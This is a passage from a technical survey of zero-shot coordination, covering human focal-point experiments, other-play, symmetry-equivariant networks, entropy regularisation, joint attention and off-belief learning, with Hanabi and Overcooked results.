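The first term is the chance that the partner noticed the wavy block, and the second is the chance that the partner did not notice it but picked it by luck. Choosing one of the plain blocks succeeds with probability (1 − *v*)/10, so the wavy block is better whenever there is any chance that the partner will notice it. If *v* is 0.2, the wavy block succeeds with probability 0.28 and a plain block with probability 0.08.

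A less unusual feature can still be the better choice if more people notice it. Suppose two of the plain blocks are red and everyone sees this. If both players pick a red block at random, they match half the time. If people who notice the grain choose the wavy block while the rest pick a red one, a player who has noticed the grain matches with probability *v*. The wavy block is therefore better only if more than half of potential partners would notice its grain.

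The calculation assumes that a partner who notices the wavy block will choose it, and this still needs a justification. Once both players have noticed the grain, they face a version of Hi-Lo in which they always match if both choose the wavy block, and match one time in ten if both pick a block at random. Variable frame theory turns the focal-point problem into a Hi-Lo game, but another theory is needed to explain why players would choose the better option in that game.

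Bardsley and Ule give the example of a coordination game with the car makers Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. Players who describe them as "the ordinary one" and "a luxury one" can see that only the first description picks out a single option. Ford was the most common choice when people played the game.

### Experiments that compare the explanations

Level-k reasoners and team reasoners can both use such redescriptions, which is why many experiments cannot distinguish the two. Bardsley and Ule avoided the problem with a game that Gintis had proposed. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount. If not, each loses the larger number. Against a partner who chooses at random, the best choices are 2 and 3, which lose an average of 5.2, while choosing 10 loses an average of 8. A team reasoner would still choose 10, because matching on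 10 is the best outcome for the pair.

Of 44 people in Amsterdam, 64 per cent chose 10 and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When a computer picked the partner's number at random, only 6 of the 44 chose 10, so they were not treating a human partner as a random one. Because 10 might have stood out as the largest number, Bardsley and Ule ran further games in which the best match was on 7, 8 or 5, and about half the players found it each time. These results are good evidence against the idea that people choose the best reply to a partner who picks at random, although a large minority did not follow team reasoning either.

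The evidence is less clear when salience replaces random choice at level 0. In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked some people to match a partner and others to guess what somebody else had picked freely. When Dutch players saw Mannheim listed with four capital cities, 17 per cent of those guessing thought another person would pick Mannheim, but 44 per cent of those trying to match chose it, as team reasoning would suggest. English players saw Calais listed with four capitals. Paris was the favourite for both guessing (51 per cent) and matching (61 per cent), which fits secondary salience. The researchers concluded that people are good at working out which way of thinking the situation calls for.

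In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) were more skeptical that people use focal points well. They gave students in San Diego three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city. The students shuffled the cards so that their order could not help. Other students guessed what someone had picked, or were explicitly told to match a partner by choosing the card that was different. The table gives the share of each group that chose the city.

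| Cards | Guessing another's pick | Trying to match | Looking for the different card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Washington, Lincoln, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Washington, Lincoln, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |

With two obscure presidents, most students found the odd one out. With two famous ones, they matched about a third of the time, no better than chance, even though nearly all could identify the odd card when told to look for it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich think famous names lead people to guess what others will find salient. If so, the Dutch players might have chosen Mannheim more often had the other towns been less well known.

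People are also inconsistent in games much like the lever game. Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested a game with four options that paid 10 and a fifth that paid 9, with labels that gave little help. Large majorities in Amsterdam chose 9 in games of this type, while players in Nottingham spread their choices almost evenly over all five options. The experimenters suspected that other games in the same session caused the difference. In Amsterdam, the focal points of those other games were odd ones out, which may have prompted players to look for a unique option again.

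Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, tried a smaller version with students in Trento. Two circles paid €10 to each player and a third paid €9. Significantly fewer than a third of the students chose the €9 circle, although its payoff was unique. Avoiding it was reasonable given what the others chose. Picking a circle that fewer than a third of players choose earns less than €3 on average, while picking either €10 circle earns more than €3.33 if the remaining players split evenly between them. An agent that always picks the unique option would therefore have done worse with these students than one that picked either of the others.

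The Trento experiment included 17 other games, and some small changes had large effects. In one game, two circles each paid €10 to one player and €9 to the other, with each circle favouring a different player, and the third paid €9 to one player and €8 to the other. Only 5.6 per cent chose the third circle. When it paid both players €9, 69 per cent chose it. Level-k reasoning predicts that nobody above level 0 will choose the third circle in either game, because level-1 players prefer the circle that pays them €10 and higher levels only switch between the two €10 circles. Team reasoning predicts that everyone will choose the third circle in both games, because players cannot tell the other two apart well enough to agree on one.

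Faillo and colleagues conclude that people find it easier to think as a team when the best joint plan pays both players equally, and harder when every alternative would pay both more if they could agree on it, as in the lever game. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, gave players an incentive to explain their reasoning and reached a similar conclusion about unequal payoffs. Team reasoning played an important part when payoffs were equal, while level-k reasoning led to frequent failures to coordinate when they were not.

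The population also doesn't seem to divide neatly into team reasoners and level-k reasoners. Most of the Trento students chose as team reasoning predicts in some games and as level-k reasoning predicts in the rest. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2013) tested both theories and a third, in which players act as though their partners can anticipate their choices, and found that each explained only part of what their players did.

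## Other-play and other methods that respect symmetry

People looking for an option that stands out can draw on labels, shared culture and habits of thought. Designers who train agents separately cannot count on these, but they can look for options that the game's structure makes unique. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which does this by discouraging agents from relying on any distinction that relabelling the game could erase.

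### Symmetries of a game

A symmetry of a Dec-POMDP is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. Formally, it is a one-to-one map φ of each of these sets onto itself that preserves the probabilities of the next state and of the observations, as well as the reward:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

Ω(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = Ω(o | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

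Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move up, down, left or right in a room with its goal in the centre. Mirroring the room from left to right gives the same task, as long as the robot's "left" and "right" moves are also swapped. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine full-value levers is a symmetry, but no symmetry moves the odd lever, because its payoff is different. Hanabi has 120 symmetries, one for each way of permuting its five colours.

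A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If τ is a history, the relabelled policy φ(π) satisfies

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

For example, if π hints red to mean "play" and φ swaps red with blue, then φ(π) hints blue to mean "play". Both policies work equally well with a partner that uses the same code. A policy that stays the same under every symmetry is symmetry-equivariant. "Always pull the odd lever" and "pull any lever at random" are both equivariant, so equivariance alone does not make a policy good.

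### The other-play objective

Where self-play maximises J(π), other-play looks for the joint policy with the highest average return after each player's policy has gone through its own random relabelling:

J_OP(π) = E[ J(φ¹(π¹), φ²(π²)) ]

Here φ¹ and φ² are independent, uniform draws from the game's symmetries. Hu and colleagues' original formula relabels only the partner, but it gives the same value because applying the same relabelling to both players does not change it.

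In the lever game, let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities with which the two players pull the odd lever. Whichever full-value lever a player prefers, the relabelling spreads that choice evenly over all nine, so two players who both avoid the odd lever match one time in nine. The objective is therefore

J_OP = 0.9*q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)/9

The other-play objective has a maximum of 0.9, which players reach when both always pull the odd lever. Two players who always pull the same full-value lever score 1 in self-play but only 1/9 in other-play. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with 30 seeds, other-play agents settled on the odd lever and earned 0.9 with both strangers and their training partners.

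### Other-play in Hanabi

In practice, the program can avoid calculating this average by drawing a separate colour permutation for each agent at the start of each training game. Each agent then plays in its own recoloured copy of the game, so one agent's red hint may reach its partner as a blue hint about blue cards. Designers can add this step to any self-play algorithm.

In the small version of Hanabi with red and blue hints, for example, the expected reward was ½(1 + *sr*), where *s* and *r* measured how strongly the sender and receiver relied on the colours. If the receiver's colours are swapped half the time, the sign of *sr* flips half the time, so the average reward is ½ whatever the code. Training therefore does not favour a code based on particular colours. A convention based on ranks still works, because recolouring the cards does not change their ranks.

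Hu and colleagues added other-play to the self-play method SAD and again trained 12 agents by each method:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points and barely lowered the self-play score. The auxiliary task, in which agents predict whether each card is playable, raised the cross-play score slightly more on its own, and combining the two methods raised it the most. Hu and colleagues also found that their best other-play agent outscored a self-play agent when each was paired with human players.

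The gain depended on the design of the agents' networks. Agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complex networks learned a wider range of strategies and cooperated less well. Many of the agents used colour hints in ways people could follow, such as to tell a partner to save a card. But one used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't change this convention, because it treats them all alike, but an unfamiliar partner wouldn't guess it.

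*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) applies other-play outside shared-reward games, to simulated people who choose between two answers. Each has an individual reward, in some cases for agreeing with neighbours. Under ordinary training, the agents rewarded for agreeing could all learn to start with the same answer before receiving any signal. Randomly swapping the two answers for each agent prevents this, because agents can then favour an answer only based on what they observe.

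### A proof with a hidden assumption

Hu and colleagues also argued that other-play is the best method designers could agree on. Without shared labels, they reasoned, a training method cannot prefer a policy to a relabelled version of it, so it must produce every version with equal probability. If two designers' methods both produce versions of π, their expected return is therefore J_OP(π). Other-play finds the π that maximises this return, so a designer whose partner uses other-play can do no better than to use it too.

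Treutlein and colleagues pointed out that this argument relies on the other-play objective having only one best policy, apart from relabelled versions of it. If there are several, two designers who both use other-play may end up with different ones, which may not work together.

Their example is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they do not, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. In the first round they can only guess, so they match half the time and earn 0 on average. If they miss, they have to guess again, because they would miss again if both repeated their choices or both switched, and since the players are interchangeable, they cannot decide which of them should switch alone.

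If they match in the first round, they can be sure of matching again, but there are two ways to do it. Both can repeat the lever that worked, or both can switch to the other one. Either plan earns

0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

which is the most that other-play allows. If one player follows "repeat after a match" and the other "switch after a match", every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and the pair earns −0.5. No symmetry turns one plan into the other, because a relabelling applies to the whole episode and cannot rename the levers between rounds. Treutlein and colleagues' other-play agents learned both plans equally often, and at that rate the average cross-play return is 0, the same as for two players who guess in both rounds.

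They suggest that the same fault, rather than incomplete training, may explain why SAD with other-play scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play. The agent that used every colour to mean "play your fifth card" would fit this explanation, since swapping the colours doesn't change its code, but the code is incompatible with others that are also unaffected by the swap.

### Breaking ties without labels

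Treutlein and colleagues made the assumption about labels precise by defining a label-free coordination game. Its players are the designers, whom they call principals. Each principal receives a copy of the same Dec-POMDP with the states, actions and observations renumbered at random, and can use any method to train agents on it. The agents' policies are then translated back into the original numbering. One agent from each principal plays with the others in the original game, and every principal receives the team's return. The label-free coordination problem is to find the best single method to recommend to all principals.

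Other-play can solve this problem if the designers also share a rule for breaking ties. In Treutlein and colleagues' version, each designer trains several other-play policies, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores come from a neural network with fixed random weights, which assigns an arbitrary number to the record of a game, much as a hash function does to a file.

Before scoring, the program renames everything in the record by order of first appearance. Pulling the same lever twice gives the record 0, 0, and switching gives 0, 1, whatever the levers' original numbers. Averaging over relabellings and player order removes any remaining influence of the labels. As a result, designers who share the network rank "repeat" and "switch" in the same order.

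Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free problem, and that no designer gains by abandoning it if the others use it. The best possible return equals the highest value of the other-play objective, J_OP, which is 0.5 in the two-stage lever game. In their experiments, agents came close to the optimum when each designer chose from up to 32 trained policies.

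Sharing the network requires the kind of arbitrary agreement that led them to reject the label-free problem as a model of zero-shot coordination. A preference for simpler policies, which might favour repeating what worked, would be easier to defend, but some games offer no reasonable way to break ties.

To show this, they added a third lever and a third round. The third lever is useless until the last round, when the team earns 1 if the first player pulls it. The two players now have different roles, so a policy can specify which of them switches after a miss in the first round. Specifying this guarantees a match in the second round, and every policy that is optimal for other-play does so. But nothing in the game indicates which player should switch. The residents of Oberlin had the same problem in deciding who should call back when a call was cut off.

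Treutlein and colleagues would prefer that both players guess again after a miss. Suppose all designers agree that players should repeat their choices after a match. Agents that also agree on who switches after a miss earn 2 on average, agents that disagree miss again and earn 1, and agents that guess earn 1.5. Assigning the role of switching is worthwhile only if the designers are more likely than not to assign it in the same way. However, no optimal solution of the label-free problem can have the players guess, because the designers in that problem can always rely on the shared tie-breaking rule.

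### Building symmetry into the network

Other-play trains agents on relabelled games but does not guarantee that they end up treating equivalent situations alike. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, provided that guarantee by changing the network instead of the training data. Their method feeds the network every relabelled version of what the agent has observed, translates each output back into the original labels and averages the results:

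S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ φ⁻¹( ψ(φ(x)) )

Here ψ is the original network, x is its input and G is the set of symmetries in the sum. The result is equivariant for any network if G is a group, meaning that combining two relabellings in G, or undoing one, gives another relabelling in G. Relabelling the input makes the sum run over the same relabellings in a different order, so the output changes only by the relabelling applied to the input.

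Averaging over all 120 colour permutations would have taken a lot of computation, so Muglich and colleagues used groups of 5 and 10 permutations. The agents they trained and then averaged with the group of 10 scored 16.08 in cross-play and lost all three lives in 19.7 per cent of games. Hu and colleagues' other-play agents scored 15.32 and lost all three lives in 30.8 per cent of games.

The same step also improves finished agents without further training. Averaging over 10 permutations raised the cross-play score of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents from 15.32 to 16.48, and that of a set of simpler self-play agents from 10.53 to 13.62. The other-play agents had trained with all 120 permutations, so their improvement indicates that training had not made them fully equivariant.

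SAD agents improved only from 2.52 to 3.61, probably because averaging can remove an arbitrary code but cannot supply a better one. If a sender hints red for playable cards and blue for useless ones, the average of that policy and its recoloured version chooses its hints at random. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that their method works best when the original network already behaves similarly across symmetries.

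### Learning which relabellings matter

Designers must know a game's symmetries to use other-play, and at least some of them to build an equivariant network. The symmetries are obvious in Hanabi, but they may be impractical to find in a large or unfamiliar task. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement by having agents learn relabellings from experience.

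An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of actions and observations that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one, even if it changes the game itself. The definition uses policies that still try each action sometimes, with a probability that rises with the action's value, so that it also covers situations an optimal team would rarely reach. Every ordinary symmetry, which leaves the game unchanged, is also an expected return symmetry. Suppose two players earn 1 immediately if both choose A, or 1 a step later if both choose B. Swapping A and B changes when the reward arrives, so it is not an ordinary symmetry, but it turns one optimal policy into the other if later rewards count in full.

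Other-play can use any set of relabellings, but the choice involves a trade-off. If the set contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, other-play is the same as self-play. If the set contains every possible relabelling, agents train mostly with partners that play badly, so they learn to play with a random partner. Muglich and colleagues wanted a set that makes training partners as varied as possible while keeping them competent.

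To find one, each designer first trains several self-play policies. The program then swaps two actions and trains a small neural network to relabel the observations so that the policies still score well. After many such attempts, the designer keeps the relabellings that cost the least and uses them for other-play. In Hanabi, each designer tried 64 swaps and kept 11 relabellings. The base algorithm was independent PPO, or IPPO, a standard method in which each agent gradually adjusts its own policy towards actions that led to more reward:

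| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| IPPO with other-play, 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| IPPO with other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Although the designers had found the 11 learned relabellings separately, they did far better than the 120 true symmetries. This supports the suspicion that much of the miscoordination in Hanabi comes from strategies that differ in more than their use of colours.

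Results in OvercookedV2 were much weaker. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because the agents did worse with the partners they trained with, so the smaller gap is poor evidence of better coordination.

The method also fails in the two-stage game with two levers, since no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". With three levers it succeeds. If the players miss in the first round, one lever remains unused, and both can move to it. If they match, both repeat, because switching would leave two levers to choose between. With 1 point per match and no penalty for a miss, this plan earns ⅓ + 1 = 4/3 points on average, the best result possible.

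### Entropy regularisation

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, got better results in Hanabi by changing a setting that ordinary training algorithms already have. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

Ent(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

It is 0 when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Designers often give agents a small bonus for entropy so that they keep exploring. With the bonus, training changes the policy in the direction

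∇J(π) + α E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇Ent(π(· | τₜ)) ]

where ∇ denotes the direction of steepest increase and the coefficient α sets the weight of the bonus.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α above which training always leads to the same symmetry-equivariant joint policy, wherever it starts. Agents from different runs are then fully compatible. The theorem assumes that policies store a separate number for each action after each possible history, and that training follows the direction above exactly and continuously.

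The proof starts with the case where α is enormous. Rewards then hardly matter, and training can come to rest only at the policy that chooses uniformly at random. Forkel and colleagues showed that there is still exactly one resting point when α is somewhat smaller, and that training reaches it from any start. This resting point must respect the game's symmetries. Relabelling it by a symmetry also gives a resting point, and since only one exists, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

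They illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. The table gives the reward they share:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, the two players learn to both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and earn 2. But agents from different runs earn −2 whenever they have learned different actions, so their average over many runs is 0. Action 3 guarantees 1. With a partner that chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn ⅓ on average and action 3 earns 1, so strong entropy regularisation favours action 3.

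In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, the agents stopped favouring action 1 or 2 somewhere between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2. At 1.2, the resting point gives actions 1 and 2 a probability of about 28 per cent each and action 3 about 44 per cent. Two players using these probabilities earn only about 0.69 because they still choose at random so often.

The remedy is to act greedily after training, always taking the most probable action. Both players then choose action 3 and earn 1. At the resting point, the most probable action also earns the most with the slightly random partner, so greedy play keeps what the agent has learned and removes the noise. It also preserves the policy's symmetry.

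The effect of the entropy bonus depends on how it enters training. A common alternative treats entropy as a reward that agents can plan to collect later, and Forkel and colleagues showed that this can have the opposite effect. They extended the three-action game so that earning 2 leads to another round with ten meaningless actions. The extra round offers a lot of entropy, so agents that plan for it have more reason to settle on action 1 or 2, and increasing α strengthens this incentive.

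In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues trained IPPO agents with different values of α and tested them with greedy play:

| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Higher α | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

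The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30 and leaves little room for improvement, because some shuffles make a score of 25 impossible. With four players, changing one setting raised the cross-play score from almost zero to 24.10. With five players, a different network design raised it to 23.59.

Researchers had treated IPPO as a baseline that could not coordinate with strangers, but they had tested it with low entropy coefficients. In Overcooked, the earlier studies that Forkel and colleagues knew of had used coefficients no higher than 0.1, whereas cross-play scores in some kitchens kept improving as the coefficient rose to 0.5.

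Designers would not need to agree on the exact coefficient either, since agents trained with different values were almost perfectly compatible if the values were high and close together. Other settings can still undo the effect, including the one that controls how much training relies on a learned estimate of future reward rather than the rewards actually received. In two-player Hanabi with α = 0.05, changing this setting from 0.9 to 0.5 left the self-play score at about 24.4 but reduced the cross-play score from 24.48 to 7.94. Forkel and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the estimate, which can favour one of several equivalent actions.

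The theorem does not directly cover the Hanabi agents, because they use neural networks and learn from samples. Forkel and colleagues originally claimed a broader result, that training in separate steps with noisy estimates would also almost surely converge to the same policy. They withdrew this claim in an erratum to the revised version after finding a mistake in the proof, but they still believe it is true.

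Even where the theorem holds, the single policy that training reaches may be poor. Forkel and colleagues give a three-action game in which players earn 3 if both choose action 1, 3 if both choose action 2, 2 if both choose action 3, and nothing if they differ. With a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn 1 on average, and action 3 earns ⅔. High-entropy training therefore favours the first two equally, and greedy players who choose between them at random earn 1.5 on average, while players who always chose action 3 would earn 2.

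The ten-lever game has the same structure. With a random partner, a full-value lever is worth 0.1 and the odd one 0.09, so agents trained with a high enough entropy bonus would avoid the odd lever and match only one time in nine. Other-play handles this game easily because it averages over relabellings of the levers, so its objective includes the risk that partners choose different levers from the identical ones.

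In Yokai, a cooperative memory game with face-down cards, Forkel and colleagues found that self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the entropy bonus was too high for the agents to learn to play effectively.

### Joint attention

Sometimes every option has an equivalent, so there is no odd lever to find. People then often follow each other's gaze. If two people have to pick the same card from five, each can look at a card, notice where the other is looking and adjust until their gazes match.

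*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) introduces MATE, a method that gives agents a similar ability. Each agent's neural network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of its input image. MATE adds the partner's latest map to the agent's own input. Training also rewards each agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. Because other-play relabels the images separately for each agent, the program translates the maps to match.

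Benintendi and colleagues first tested MATE on the five-card problem. Agents have seven steps to exchange attention maps and then each privately choose a card, earning a reward of 1 if their choices match. Ordinary IPPO agents always matched with their training partners but matched with strangers at chance, one time in five. Other-play agents were at chance with both. Entropy coefficients as large as 100,000 did not improve matching with strangers either. MATE agents matched 87 per cent of the time with their training partners and 82 per cent with strangers.

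MATE agents receive information that the other agents lack, so their advantage does not come from better training alone. But the extra information was not enough without the rest of the method. When Benintendi and colleagues removed the training reward for attending to the same objects, the agents' performance fell to chance. Without other-play, the agents returned to private conventions and matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance in cross-play.

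In a foraging game, two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples, and collecting each apple required both agents. MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play and IPPO scored 0.229. MATE's advantage was less certain in an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook can see the recipe. It averaged 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 125.3 for the best high-entropy agents and 116.8 for other-play, but its lead over the high-entropy agents was within the uncertainty of their score. The cooks' views overlapped in only 262 of 400 timesteps on average, which limited how often they could share attention.

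In the same kitchen, other-play scored much higher than the 47 points Gessler and colleagues had reported. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to centring each agent's image on that agent. With the original images, agents had also formed conventions tied to fixed positions in the kitchen, which swapping the ingredients did not remove.

MATE needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and its agents must be able to read each other's attention maps. Developers of different agents would therefore have to agree on a format for those maps. Benintendi and colleagues tested only agents that shared code but had different seeds.

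## Off-belief learning and levels of reasoning

Methods that respect symmetry stop agents from favouring one of several interchangeable options, but they still allow some arbitrary conventions that treat those options alike. Suppose the red 1 and red 2 are already on the table in Hanabi and a player has just drawn the red 3. Their partner can tell them to play it by hinting either "3" or "red". Whether agents habitually use rank hints or colour hints for this purpose, they treat all five colours alike, so other-play can produce either habit.

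Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, found that their other-play agents, which mostly used rank hints, averaged 22.81 points with a partner that did the same but 4.05 with an agent that preferred colour hints. That agent preferred colour hints because the researchers had rewarded it for giving them early in training.

Off-belief learning (OBL) avoids this problem by controlling what agents infer from each other's choices. When a partner hints that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is green, so that information is grounded. A player who also concludes that the card is playable is assuming something about when the partner gives colour hints. At its first level, OBL trains agents to use only grounded information.

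### Separating the past from the future

In self-play, how an agent should give hints depends on how its partners read them, and vice versa. OBL breaks this circle by having each agent interpret past actions as if all players had followed a fixed policy π₀. The agent assumes that from now on everyone will follow π₁, the policy it is learning.

Let τⁱ be everything player i has observed and done so far, and let τ be a full history of the game, including the cards player i cannot see. Many full histories may fit what the player knows. Their probabilities, if everyone had followed π₀, make up the player's belief:

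B₀(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π₀)

The value of the player's position is the average return from drawing a history from this belief and continuing with π₁:

V₀→₁(τⁱ) = E[ V₁(τ) ], with τ drawn from B₀(· | τⁱ)

V₁(τ) is the return that players can expect if they all follow π₁ from τ onwards. The value of an action, Q₀→₁(a | τⁱ), is found in the same way, by adding its immediate reward to the average return from then on. The new policy gives better actions a higher probability:

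π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q₀→₁(a | τⁱ)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q₀→₁(b | τⁱ)/T)

The temperature T is a positive number that designers choose in advance. As it approaches 0, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the best action.

Hu and colleagues proved that π₀ and T determine a single policy π₁, whatever the seed. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, an action's value depends only on the rewards and on the player's belief, which π₀ fixes, so there is only one possible π₁ for that move. The policy at the move before depends on a belief that π₀ also fixes and on the policy for the last move, which is now settled, and so on back to the start. The argument fails for self-play because the belief there depends on the policy that players are still learning.

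If π₀ chooses actions at random, or by any rule that ignores private information, π₁ approaches an optimal grounded policy as T approaches 0. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which a player normally gives more weight to histories in which the partner was more likely to act as they did. A random partner is equally likely to give a hint whatever cards the player holds, so the hint's probability cancels out and the player learns only its literal content.

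Agents with a grounded policy still communicate. They expect their partner to make good use of any facts they reveal, so they have a reason to reveal useful ones.

In a large game, nobody can calculate the belief exactly. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on games between π₀ players to predict a player's own hand, one card at a time. During OBL training, the program repeatedly draws a hand from this network, simulates the agent's action and the partner's response under π₁ with that hand, and uses the result to update the action's value. The real game continues with the real cards. Giving self-play agents the grounded belief as an extra input would not work, because they could still develop private codes.

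The uniqueness theorem covers games of limited length in which players take turns. If players act simultaneously and only once, there are no earlier actions to reinterpret, and OBL is the same as self-play. Designers can instead have the players move in order and hide the first move from the second player, but the result may be poor. In the ten-lever game, the second player would assume the first chose at random and avoid the odd lever, as agents trained with a high entropy bonus would. The first player would anticipate this and avoid it too.

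### The cat-and-dog game

A small game shows how OBL differs from other methods. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. She can switch a light on, leave it off, reveal the pet to Bob for a penalty of 3, or bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1. Otherwise, Bob can bail out for a reward of 1 or guess the animal, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. The payoffs come from Forkel and colleagues' version of a game in Hu and colleagues' paper.

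In self-play, Alice and Bob learn to use the light as a code, in which "on" means cat and "off" means dog, or the reverse. Each scores 10 with a partner who uses the same code and −10 with one who uses the opposite code, so the average score with partners from many training runs is 0.

With OBL and a random π₀, Bob learns nothing from the light. If he guessed, he would be right half the time and earn 0 on average, so he bails out for 1. If Alice reveals the pet, he guesses correctly and earns 10. Alice expects this, so she gives up 3 to reveal the pet, and the pair earns 7. Agents from other runs do the same.

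Cognitive hierarchies also start with a random policy, but they use it to predict the partner's future moves as well. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to choose at random among his three options even after seeing the pet, which earns ⅓ on average:

| Alice's action | Return she expects in OBL | Return she expects with a random Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Light on or off | 1 | 0.33 |
| Reveal the pet | 7 | −2.67 |
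| Bail out | 1 | 1 |

The level-1 Alice therefore bails out. In principle, a level-2 Alice could discover that revealing the pet is worthwhile, since a level-1 Bob guesses correctly when he sees it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, however, the higher-level agents adopted private codes instead.

High entropy regularisation, which keeps agents' choices close to random during training, finds the revealing strategy when revealing the pet costs 3 but misses it when it costs 8. Even at a cost of 8, revealing would earn 10 − 8 = 2 if Bob guessed correctly, which is better than bailing out. But a large entropy bonus makes Bob unreliable even when he can see the pet. With an entropy coefficient of 8.1, he would guess correctly about 71 per cent of the time, guess wrongly 6 per cent and bail out 23 per cent, earning about 6.7 on average. Revealing is then worth 3.7 to Alice if it costs 3, and −1.3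 if it costs 8. Forkel and colleagues found that, at a cost of 8, Alice bails out once the bonus is high enough to prevent private codes. OBL with a low temperature would still lead her to reveal the pet, because it makes Bob cautious only in how he interprets past actions.

### Adding conventions one level at a time

A purely grounded player wastes information, since a sensible partner usually has a reason for giving one hint instead of another. OBL can recover some of this information by repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of the random policy. Level-2 agents interpret past actions as if level-1 players had chosen them, level-3 agents as if level-2 players had, and so on.

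This process produces conventions without an arbitrary choice. When a level-1 agent in Hanabi points out a card, it first hints the colour or the rank, whichever is more likely to leave the partner with a card that is safe to play. Level-2 agents learn this pattern and treat the choice of hint as evidence about the card. Later levels strengthen the pattern and add finer distinctions. Separate runs can develop the same conventions because they start from the same grounded policy.

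People's reasoning in coordination games also seems to go through a limited number of levels, but in the usual models, such as cognitive hierarchies, each level responds to partners who reason less deeply. An OBL agent at any level instead expects its partner to play as well as it does from the current move on. In a turn-based game where everyone can see everything, OBL therefore finds the best policy at the first level, while a cognitive hierarchy may need as many levels as the game has moves.

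Hu and colleagues also proved that self-play returns can fall by at most a small amount from one level to the next, and that this amount vanishes as T approaches 0. Training is less exact in practice, and in their version of the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels because small errors about rare situations grew from one level to the next.

### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained five two-player agents at each level, counting a game as 0 if the team lost all three lives. They also tested the agents with rank-hinting and colour-hinting partners and with a human proxy, a network that imitates players in 240,954 online games:

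| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank-hinting agent | With colour-hinting agent | With human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

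The level-1 agents scored 20.92 using grounded information alone. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. For another 28 per cent they knew only the rank, which was often enough because a card of that rank would be playable whatever its colour. They also gambled on unknown cards late in the game if they had lives to spare.

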